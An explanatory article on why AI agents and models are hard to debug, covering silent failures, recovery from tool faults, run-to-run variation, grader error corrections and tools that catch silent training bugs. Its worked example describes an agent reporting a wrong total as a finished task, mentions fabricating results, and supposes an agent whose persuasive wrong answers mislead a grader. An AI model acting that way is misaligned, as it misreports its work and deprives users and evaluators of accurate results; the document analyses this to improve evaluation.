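# Why AI systems are hard to debug: models that work around faults, models that fail silently, and what test scores can show

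## How an AI system is tested and debugged

Debugging means finding out why a computer system went wrong and fixing it. It usually starts with testing, in which someone gives the system a task with a known answer and checks the result. Both are routine for ordinary software but harder for systems built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. One reason is that such a system can keep running after one of its parts breaks. It may still reach the right answer another way, or it may give a wrong answer that looks exactly like a right one. In either case, someone who sees only the answer won't learn about the broken part.

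Most of the systems discussed here are agents. An agent is a language model that works in steps using tools, such as a file reader or a web browser. It calls a tool, gets a result, and chooses the next step, repeating this until it submits an answer. For example, an agent might have to total a company's March sales from a file with 2,000 rows, where the true total is $84,000. Suppose the file reader has a defect that makes it stop after 1,000 rows without an error message, and those rows add up to $51,000.

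### Where a fault can sit

A fault is a defect in any part of a system: the code, the data, the tools, the model, or the test itself. A fault in code is also called a bug. A failure is a wrong or missing result. A system can easily have a fault that doesn't cause a failure. The file reader has had its fault since it was written, but the fault has never caused a failure on files of fewer than 1,000 rows.

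The deepest layer is training, in which code feeds data through a network and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs. The effect of a mistake in that code or data can remain in the weights long after the code has stopped running. Serving software then loads the weights onto processors and answers requests, usually from many users at once. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and loop around the model that make it an agent. The tools are also programs, with their own bugs.

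A test adds two more layers, the harness and the grader. The harness is the software that runs the test, from setting up the files to collecting the result. The grader marks that result as pass or fail. It can be a rule, a test program, a person or another language model, called an LLM judge.

In the March job, the harness copies the sales file into a clean folder and starts the agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the serving software, which runs it through the weights and returns text, here a request to open the file. The scaffold runs the file reader, adds the 1,000 rows to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model writes a short script to add up the column, the scaffold runs the script, and the agent submits a number. The harness passes the number to the grader, which compares it with an answer key. Throughout, the harness keeps a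 log of what the agent received, did and produced. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's starting instructions come partly from the benchmark (the set of test tasks), partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that provides the model. Reconstructing what the agent received can therefore take some work.

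Publications use "scaffold" and "harness" in different ways. Kirgis and colleagues separate the two as just described. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "agent harness" for everything around the model, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for roughly what others call the scaffold.

Faults and design choices in these outer layers can change a score substantially. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test on which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing Python packages that the scaffold lacked. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the configuration of the machines that run a coding test can shift results by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI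 agents* mentions a grading rule that penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

So a score belongs to the whole stack. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) puts this as a formula, in which the score on one attempt is a function of four things:

score = f(task, agent, environment, scorer)

"Agent" here includes the scaffold, which can matter more than the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five parts of an agent's set-up on four scientific tasks. The information they gave the agent about the task made more difference than the size of its model or the time it had. All three models came from one family, so the ranking may not hold for models that differ more in ability.

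### What debugging needs

With an ordinary program, the work starts from a report that something failed. Ko, in *Debugging*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual phases: reproduce the failure, cut the input down to the smallest one that still triggers it, trace it to a place in the code, and repair that place. (Ko's "defect" is what is here a fault; Ko keeps "fault" for the bad state a program gets into while running.)

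Suppose a conventional sales program crashes on the March file, and crashes again when an engineer reruns it. The engineer keeps halving the file until one row is left, in which someone has typed the amount as "1,200" with a comma. The error message identifies the line of code that turns text into numbers. The engineer changes that line, runs the full file, and gets a total. Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* calls the resulting theory of the crash a diagnosis, because it explains the failure and predicts what will happen next, such as the failure disappearing after the fix.

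All of this depends on the failure being visible, reproducible, and traceable to a specific place in the code. When the agent with the broken file reader fails, none of these conditions may hold.

*Robust AI*, another textbook chapter, contrasts ordinary software, which often fails loudly, with machine learning systems, which often fail silently, meaning without an error, warning or admission. Ordinary software can also fail silently. In one of the chapter's examples, a data system at Facebook occasionally reported that valid files had a size of zero, so it couldn't decompress them and their entries went missing from the output. Engineers had a hard time diagnosing the fault because the same computation often returned the correct size. The March job has a similar problem, with a language model added. Nobody files a report, because $51,000 is a reasonable figure for a month's sales, and a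 search of the log for the word "error" finds nothing.

Suppose somebody spots the wrong total and runs the job again. This time the agent counts the rows first, finds that half are missing and gets the right answer. The problem may still be there, because language models pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so another run could go differently. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory identical requests give identical text.

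A model often gives different replies to the same request even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City", and more differences appeared later. They arose because the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.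 Fixing the order made all 1,000 replies identical but slowed the model down.

Agents make the variation worse, because each step builds on the last. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on 500 software repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Across repeated runs of the same setup, the overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on more than a third of the tasks. The strongest model was more consistent but still had mixed results on about 27%. All three were open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), well behind the best of late 2026,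 so the exact figures won't carry over to newer models.

Scores can vary much more between runs on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variance in score among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

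When a failure is intermittent, it is hard to confirm a fix as well as to reproduce the failure. Suppose the agent gets the March total wrong in one run out of ten. An engineer changes something and then sees ten correct runs in a row. Even if the change did nothing, there was about a 35% chance of that happening (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). It takes 29 correct runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and few people will do that many when each run lasts several hours.

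The remaining difficulty is locating the fault. The file reader's fault is in a line of code, and an engineer who suspects the file reader can debug it in the usual way. But the total was also wrong because the model treated 1,000 rows as the whole file. That behaviour comes from the weights and everything in the prompt, not from a line of code, so an engineer can't step through it with a debugger. The engineer can add an instruction to the prompt, but it may not work. Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking an agent to verify its answer barely changed how it verified, whereas giving it a dedicated checking tool changed that a good deal.

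Otherwise the engineer has to experiment. Fault injection means breaking one part on purpose to see how the system responds, as researchers have done by cutting tool results short. Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network or prompt to measure its effect. Both can show that a failure is rarer without a certain part, which is useful but locates the fault much less precisely than a line number would.

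### Five ways the March job can end

In the best case, the agent compares the number of rows it received with the count at the top of the file, finds 1,000 missing, reads the rest another way and submits $84,000. Getting the right result despite a fault is called recovery. If the agent doesn't mention the broken file reader in its answer, the only record of the fault is in the log.

The agent can also get the right total by luck. In another month's file, the rows that the file reader drops happen to be orders followed by their refunds, which cancel out. The agent adds up half the file and checks nothing, but its total is correct to the dollar. Testers call this coincidental correctness, and they have a formal account of how faulty code can run without affecting the output.

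The agent might instead fail honestly by stopping and reporting that it could read only 1,000 of 2,000 rows and can't give a total.

Or it submits $51,000 as the total for March. This is a silent failure and also a false success, a claim that the task is done when the state of things shows that it isn't. Anthropic's example is a flight-booking agent that announces a booking, when what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. (Had the agent made up figures for the missing rows, that would be fabrication: stating a specific result it never obtained.)

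In the last case, the agent recovers exactly as before and submits $84,000, but whoever wrote the answer key used the same broken file reader. The key therefore lists $51,000, and the grader marks the agent's answer wrong.

| Ending | Result right? | Method sound? | Fault reported? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Yes | Yes | No | Pass |
| Lucky total | Yes | No | No | Pass |
| Honest failure | No total given | Yes | Yes | Fail |
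| False success | No | No | No | Fail |
| Wrong answer key | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |

The last column alone doesn't show whether an agent recovered or got lucky, though the lucky agent will be wrong on the next file without refunds. It also doesn't distinguish between the three fails, which would have very different effects in an office. The honest failure takes up ten minutes of someone's time, while the false success puts a wrong figure in the accounts. The wrong answer key is worse still, because an agent that adds up half the file and stops will match it every time, which turns the false success into a pass.

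### Validity

Validity is how well a test score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish internal validity, which is whether the score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure, from external validity, which is whether that ability carries over to real use.

The lucky total and the wrong key are both problems of internal validity, but the first raises the score and the second lowers it. Over a few hundred tasks, these errors can cancel out. With ten lucky passes and ten wrongful fails, for example, the average score is correct only by accident.

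Kirgis and colleagues use "internal validity" a little loosely by older standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses it for whether the thing that changed caused the difference in results, and uses "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. The older sense is useful when comparing two models. Arize, a monitoring company, gives an example in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, its write-up of a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. Buleandra tested a newer model on data analysis tasks, and it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. Buleandra then read the logs and found that the newer model tended to limit the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After the harness was repaired, much of the gain disappeared. The two models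 had behaved differently, but the nine-point gap overstated the improvement in ability.

External validity can fail even when every mark is correct. For example, an agent might learn to check the row count at the top of every test file. If the company's real files have no row count, the agent can't recover the way it did in the test. Kirgis and colleagues found a real case in a simulated airline help desk. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same score for consistent success. But when the simulated customer pushed for something against company policy, as real customers do, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

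The line between the two kinds depends on the claim being tested, as Kirgis and colleagues concede in a footnote. If the March job tests whether a model can total a table, the broken file reader is a flaw in the measurement and reduces internal validity. If the job tests a particular product, including its file reader, then $51,000 is a fair result for that product, and the open question is whether customers will get the same file reader.

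## Why a passing score does not prove a working system

Long before anyone tested a language model, software testers had worked out how a faulty program can pass its tests. Voas and Miller's *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* lists three things that must happen, in order, before a fault causes a failure. The program must run the faulty code, that code must put a wrong value into the program's state (everything the program holds in memory at that moment), and the wrong value must affect the output. Testers usually call these steps reachability, infection and propagation. If any of them doesn't happen, the test passes even though the fault is still there.

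For example, when the broken file reader from the March job reads a 900-row file, it runs its faulty code but has nothing to cut off, so there is no infection. On the March file, the missing rows corrupt the state and the total comes out wrong. When the missing rows are orders and their refunds, the state is just as corrupt, but the corruption doesn't reach the total because the amounts cancel out.

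### How ordinary programs hide faults

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) divides coincidental correctness into a weak form, in which the faulty code runs but does no damage, and a strong form, in which it corrupts the program's state but the output is still right. Its example of the weak form is a function that finds the median of three numbers, x, y and z, but has a line that copies y into the result where it should copy x. The function wrongly returns 1 as the median of 2, 1 and 3, but it returns the right answer for 3, 3 and 5 because x and y are equal.

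For the strong form, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, give a function that should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3. A later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. If the input is 5, the function holds 15 where it should hold 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the answer is right. If the input is 4, it holds 12 instead of 6 and returns 0 instead of 2. (Jahangirova and colleagues call the strong form "failed error propagation".)

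The error disappears here because taking a remainder discards information, reducing any positive number to 0, 1, 2 or 3. Voas and Miller divide the number of possible inputs to an operation by the number of possible outputs to estimate how easily it hides errors. By that measure, a pass/fail grade is an extreme case because it reduces an agent's whole log, which can be thousands of steps long, to one of two values.

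How often this happens depends on where the tester looks. Both teams studied Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six Java projects. Abou Assi and colleagues added a check just after each fault and found 38.1 times as many tests with strong coincidental correctness as failing tests. Jahangirova and colleagues found essentially none when they tested single methods (a method is a small unit of code), but a rate of 11.4% when they ran a whole program, a tool that compresses JavaScript files. A further experiment by Abou Assi and colleagues on two other programs helps reconcile these results. In it, the corruption always survived to the end of the faulty function and disappeared somewhere after it. A longer path from the fault to the output therefore gives an error more chances to disappear, and an agent's path is very long. The rates don't carry over to agents. Even for ordinary programs,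 earlier studies reported anything from about 5% to 78%, often using small programs and artificial faults.

*A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990) turned the theory into a way to find the places in a program "where faults can easily hide". The method estimates how often runs reach a given line, how often a small deliberate change to that line corrupts the state, and how often a corrupted value there changes the output. If those rates are 50%, 35% and 30%, a fault on that line would make only about 5% of runs fail, and 20 random tests would all pass about a third of the time. Voas and Miller add that faults like this are the hardest to debug because they produce very few failures to use as clues.

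Testers can catch more faults by checking a program's state as well as its output. *Ripples of a Mutation* describes an experiment with more than 43,000 small deliberate changes to programs, tested across 1.1 million runs. Many of the changes that the tests missed had corrupted the state in ways a tester could have observed.

### How training and recovery hide more

When an error disappears in an ordinary program, it is usually by accident, as when a remainder operation happens to cancel it. AI systems also have processes that compensate for faults, one during training and one while the system runs.

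Suppose the company trains a simple model to forecast next month's sales from regional figures, and a bug records one region's sales in cents instead of dollars. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the forecasting error, so that region's weight ends up 100 times smaller than it should be. The forecasts are as good as they would have been with correct data, and they pass the tests because the test data comes through the same buggy code. When somebody fixes the bug, the figures arrive in dollars but the model still has the small weight, so the region barely affects the forecast. A large network has many more weights to adjust, so it can compensate for more complicated faults, though it may lose some accuracy.

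A running agent can also compensate for a fault by calling a broken tool again or finding a way around it. In the testers' terms, this recovery stops the error from propagating, though not necessarily in every run. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the company's tests missed faults users had noticed partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

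### Models with equal scores can behave differently

A passing score can mislead even if no part of the system has a fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, but the model hasn't seen it. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer any of them. If the training process selects a model by score alone, it returns an arbitrary one from the set.

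If no test file has more than 1,000 rows, an agent that always counts the rows and one that never does can both total every file correctly and get the same score. The difference appears only when the company gives them the longer March file.

To look for this in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same code and data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary score doesn't cover. A stress test might compare results for different groups of patients, add noise to images, or change one detail of an input to see if the output changes when it shouldn't. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models that scored about the same on held-out data differed in the stress tests.

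Underspecification is a separate problem from a misleading training set. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any model with the best possible score would have learned to use it. Retraining with a new seed wouldn't fix this, but a stress test on one model would reveal a defect that the others share. With underspecification, the next model trained the same way may behave differently, so each one needs its own test.

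Newer work on language models provides similar but less direct evidence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports training five copies of each model on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model, the score for harmful replies was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This shows how much the seed can matter, but not that the copies were equally good at everything else. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to the original pattern. Across three seeds, measures of cognitive bias varied slightly more than scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

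### One score, three systems

A simple formula shows how much a single score can hide:

P = c(1 − f + fr) + (1 − c)g

P is the expected pass rate, and c is the share of tasks that the system can do when everything works. A fault disrupts a share f of the runs, and the system recovers in a share r of those. The system passes a task it can't really do with probability g, whether through luck, a shortcut or an overly lenient grader. The formula assumes that the fault is equally likely to disrupt any task and that the system is equally likely to recover on any task.

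Here are three invented systems that all score 70%:

| System | c | f | r | g | Passes per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0 | – | 0 | 70 ordinary passes |
| Faulty | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 60 undisturbed, 10 after recovery |
| Lucky | 0.60 | 0 | – | 0.25 | 60 ordinary, 10 lucky |

After repair, the faulty system scores 80%. The system without a fault needs a better model, so an engineer could spend weeks looking for a fault in it and find nothing. The lucky system would drop to 60% on a test where luck couldn't help. Someone who has only the scores can't tell what each system needs.

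The faulty system is plausible. Its fault causes a third of its failures (10 of 30), and Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks.

Running more tasks gives a more precise value for P, but that one value can't determine the formula's four unknowns. An evaluator needs other evidence, such as a count of the runs in which a tool failed, or a test on tasks that can't be passed by luck.

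### Why statistics can miss a fault

Comparing a suspect version of the system with one known to work should reveal a fault that lowers the score, given enough runs. But when the model works around the fault, the drop in score is smaller, and detecting it takes a very large number of runs.

Say that the working version passes a share p of its tasks. In the suspect version, the fault disrupts a share f of the runs that would have passed, and the system recovers in a share r of those. It therefore loses the rest:

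drop = p · f · (1 − r)

The usual formula for comparing two pass rates gives the number of tasks needed in each arm, meaning for each of the two versions:

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / drop²

The 15.7 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so the number of tasks needed grows as 1/(1 − r)². If a system recovers from nine faults in ten, the drop is one tenth as large as it would be with no recovery, and detecting it takes 100 times as many tasks.

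The numbers below are illustrative and use p = 0.8 and f = 0.16. Only the value of f has a real source, the worst hour of the 2025 Claude incident.

| Recovery rate | Drop in score | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 points | about 150 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 points | about 600 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 points | about 15,000 |

A test with 500 tasks per arm can reliably detect a drop of about 7 points, so in this example the fault is likely to go unnoticed if the system recovers from more than about 45% of the disruptions.

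The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that both versions' pass rates have equal variance. Without the equal-variance assumption, the figure rises only from 150 to about 180. Independence matters more, because repeated runs of the same task tend to fail together, so running 150 tasks 100 times each is less informative than running 15,000 different tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce the number needed.

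If each arm is a separately trained model, scores also vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training one recipe repeatedly with different seeds. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the choice of items alone gives an uncertainty of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Adding more items doesn't remove it, so an evaluator would have to train several models for each arm.

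All this applies to someone who looks only at scores. In the example, the fault still disrupts 16% of runs, however often the model recovers. If it leaves a recognisable mark in the log, such as an error message, 20 logs have a 97% chance of containing at least one case. So reading 20 logs might reveal a fault that would take 15,000 graded tasks per arm to detect from the scores. Looking for such marks doesn't help with the March file reader, which gives no error message.

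### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

So far the grader's mistakes have been part of g, or left out. If an evaluator knows how often the grader is wrong, it's possible to correct the score for that. Two numbers describe the grader. Sensitivity is the share of right results that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong results that it fails. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening, where the aim is to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test:

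true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 70% of an agent's results. The corrected estimate of the share that are right is 0.40 / 0.65, or 61.5%. To check this, take 1,000 results of which 615 are right. The grader passes about 584 of the right ones and about 116 of the 385 wrong ones, for a total of about 700, or 70%.

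*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low scores and understates high ones. For the grader in the example, the switch happens at a true score of about 86%. A system that is right 95% of the time would therefore score below 95%, because the grader would have few wrong results to pass by mistake and many right ones to fail.

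Lee and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of results that both people and the LLM judge have graded. These estimates add uncertainty. With 1,000 graded results and a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong results, the 61.5% above would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, compared with about four if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

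In simulations with a similar judge, Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The correction brought the estimates for all six models closer to the human votes, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. By their measure, none of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough to make the procedure worthwhile. An evaluator would have got a more precise answer by using the same number of human labels to grade the models directly. On an easier benchmark, a fairly small judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was accurate enough.

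*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers make similar points. Its judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs, and the study applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption that the error rates are the same throughout as a limitation.

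The correction can also produce nonsense. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the products that AI systems recommended were in a given catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction is also unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors. If they add up to exactly 1, the grader passes right and wrong results equally often and the formula is undefined, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes.

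Comparing two models is even riskier, because the grader may not be equally accurate on both. Suppose a second agent is also right 61.5% of the time, but writes its wrong answers so persuasively that the grader's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The grader now passes 73.8% of its results. An evaluator who corrects this score using the old specificity would estimate the agent's accuracy at 67.5%. Although the two agents are equally accurate, their raw scores differ by about four points and their corrected scores by six.

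Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. An LLM judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen 2.5's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++, an alternative method that also needs human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 15 points.

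Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before relying on a shared correction, and making a weaker claim if the rates are high or differ much. Passing this check doesn't guarantee an accurate result. On mathematics questions, the judge was reasonably good and its error rates didn't clearly differ between the models, which were almost exactly tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 nearly nine points behind.

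Even a perfect grader would pass the March agent, because its total was correct, if only by luck. The correction adjusts only for grading errors, so the corrected score still includes passes where the agent recovered from a fault or got the right answer by luck.

### Recovery as an ability

One could reasonably object that this treats a strength as a nuisance. Tools and websites fail in real use, and an agent that finds another way to do the job is more useful than one that stops. On this view, the faulty system in the table should keep its 70% score, including the 10 passes that came after a recovery, because excluding them would understate what a customer gets.

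Software engineers had much the same argument in the 1990s. Voas and Miller wanted developers to write programs with high "testability", meaning that any fault would be likely to cause a failure during testing. If such a program passes its tests, that is good reason to think it has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, replied that most programs contain faults, and that a program is more useful the less often its faults cause failures. High testability makes faults easier to find, but any fault that testing misses is also more likely to cause failures for users.

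They propose keeping the program robust and letting the tester see inside it. They separate the chance that an internal error causes a failure from the chance that a tester notices the error. A developer can lower the chance of failure by adding ways to recover, and raise the chance of detection by checking the program's internal state. In one of their examples, three versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, vote on each answer. If one version is wrong, the other two outvote it and the user gets the right answer, but a tester who can see the votes knows that one version has a fault.

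Suppose a fault disrupts 16% of an agent's runs, and the agent recovers in 90% of those. Users see a failure in only 1.6% of runs. If the developers add a check that catches 95% of the disruptions, they see the fault in about 15% of runs, and the agent still recovers as often as before.

So a test of whether the whole system works should count recoveries as successes. But its result holds only for conditions like those in the test. If the faulty system can no longer work around the fault, perhaps because someone removes a backup tool, its score falls from 70% to 60%. The score also doesn't measure any extra time and money spent on recoveries.

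To find out whether a particular part is broken, it's better to test it without the model, which can work around the fault and hide it. For the March file reader, that means giving it a file with 2,000 rows and counting how many it returns. Testing a part by itself is much harder when the part is the model's weights or the code that trained them.

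## Studies of training bugs that raise no error

When one region's sales reached the forecasting model in cents, training shrank that region's weight and the forecasts were still correct. Training can hide a mistake in the training code the same way. *Practical Methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), gives an example involving biases, the numbers that a layer of a network adds after multiplying its inputs by the weights.

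Training consists of many small corrections. At each step, the code computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. It also computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if a given weight or bias went up a little. It then moves each weight and bias a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

b ← b − α × gradient

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In the textbook's example, a programmer forgets the gradient and writes b ← b − α. The bias then falls by the same amount at every step, whatever the data.

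### The bias bug in a one-layer model

Take a model that forecasts a shop's daily takings, in hundreds of dollars, from the temperature t (in degrees above or below average) and the number of opening hours h:

forecast = w₁t + w₂h + b

Suppose the shop opens for 10 hours every day and its true takings are 2t + 30. The weights and the bias start at zero, the learning rate is 0.001, and the loss is half the squared error. After 100,000 steps, the faulty rule has pushed b down to −100. But because h is always 10, the term w₂h works as a second bias, and training has raised w₂ to 12.999, which almost exactly offsets the error in b. On a day of average temperature, the model forecasts 10 × 12.999 − 100 = 29.99, and the right answer is 30.

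The only sign of the bug in the forecasts is that they are 0.01 too low. Training raises w₂ only while the forecast is too low, so the forecast has to stay slightly low for w₂ to keep offsetting the falling bias. At each step, the bias lowers the forecast by α, and the correction to w₂ raises it by α × h² × shortfall. The two balance when the shortfall is 1/h², which is 0.01 for 10 hours. If the constant input were 1 instead of 10, the forecast would be 1 unit too low. Without a constant input, the forecast would keep falling and somebody would notice. This is why the textbook says only that the weights "may be able to adapt", depending on the inputs.

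The problem appears when the shop shortens its day to 8 hours. The faulty model then forecasts takings of about 4, whereas a model trained from the same starting point with the correct rule would forecast about 24.

### Why there is no general test

Testers normally compare a result with the correct one, but nobody knows in advance the correct weights for a new network. The textbook's example is a classifier that gets 5% of its test cases wrong. That error rate could be the best achievable on the task, or it could be caused by a bug.

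A falling loss doesn't rule out a bug either. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it shows the model is fitting the data it receives, which may be the wrong data. In one of the paper's cases, the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of certain weight matrices in all 32 of the model's experts, the specialised sub-networks that such a model chooses between. The matrices were square, so no check on their dimensions failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell from there, and the run passed the checks for stable training. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have seen the problem at the first step.

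In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sort silent bugs in software libraries into nine kinds and find a fully general test for only one, wrong gradients. The test moves a number slightly up and down, measures how the output changes, and compares the result with the gradient that the code computed. The shop model would pass this test because its gradients are right, even though the faulty rule doesn't use one of them.

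Engineers therefore test something narrower than "is this training run correct?"

### Comparing a run with a trusted one

One way to detect these bugs is to compare the training program with a second program that should compute the same thing. Large models train on many processors (GPUs) at once, and the code that divides up the work is complicated. A small version of the model can also run on a single GPU with much simpler code. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs the model both ways for one training step and compares the intermediate results layer by layer.

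The two never match exactly, because of rounding. To measure how much difference is normal, TTrace runs the single-GPU version twice, the second time with its inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. The differences at each layer help set that layer's threshold. When TTrace finds a difference above the threshold, it feeds identical inputs to each layer in both versions, so that an error in an early layer can't spread and make later ones look faulty.

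The tool detected 11 known silent bugs that the team had reproduced in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and 3 new ones. One of the known bugs would have been slow to detect from the loss, because the faulty run's loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to drift 3% away from the correct run's.

Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, applies the same idea to everything from the training data to the exported model. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across three frameworks and five newly released models, 32 of them silent. Comparisons with a reference first revealed 29 of those 32. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the checks for stable training. The training code for GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, left out the token that ends a reply, so the model wasn't trained to stop. It could still learn from the rest of each conversation,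 and the loss fell as usual.

Comparing two settings of the same framework cannot reveal a bug in the code they share, because the bug affects both. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by using each model's official release as the reference, but one of their five models had no suitable version, and their check of its layers was inconclusive. Their threshold for flagging a fault, 4 times the normal noise, also leaves little margin. In the runs they examined, correct code differed from the reference by up to 3.44 times the noise, and faulty code by at least 4.35 times.

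### Checking rules learned from healthy runs

An engineer without a trusted copy of a run to compare against can still check invariants, which are rules that any correct run should obey. For example, if several GPUs hold copies of the same weights, the copies should stay identical.

A bug broke that rule during the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. The code was supposed to limit very large gradients, but for layers that every GPU held in full, it did so only on the first GPU, so the copies of those layers slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers found the problem after ten days, while investigating something else. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, reproduced the bug in a small model. After 4,000 steps, merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on test data by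 4.7%.

Writing such rules by hand for every framework would take too long, so the paper's tool, TrainCheck, infers them. It runs example programs that are known to work, records which functions they call and how the model's state changes, and proposes rules from a set of templates. It keeps the rules that fit the records and the conditions under which each applies. A run on two GPUs was enough to infer the rule violated in BLOOM's training.

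The team first collected 88 silent errors from bug reports, forums and industry accounts. User code and frameworks each caused 32% of them, and the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware, compilers and other sources. To test TrainCheck, the team reproduced 20 errors, 6 from this collection and 14 new ones. TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 within one training step of the error's first effect. Monitors that watch the loss and accuracy caught 2, and in both cases the model had stopped learning altogether. The two errors that TrainCheck missed did not affect anything it tracks. In one, the code miscounted the steps and ended training too early, and in the other, the code damaged the saved copy of the model.

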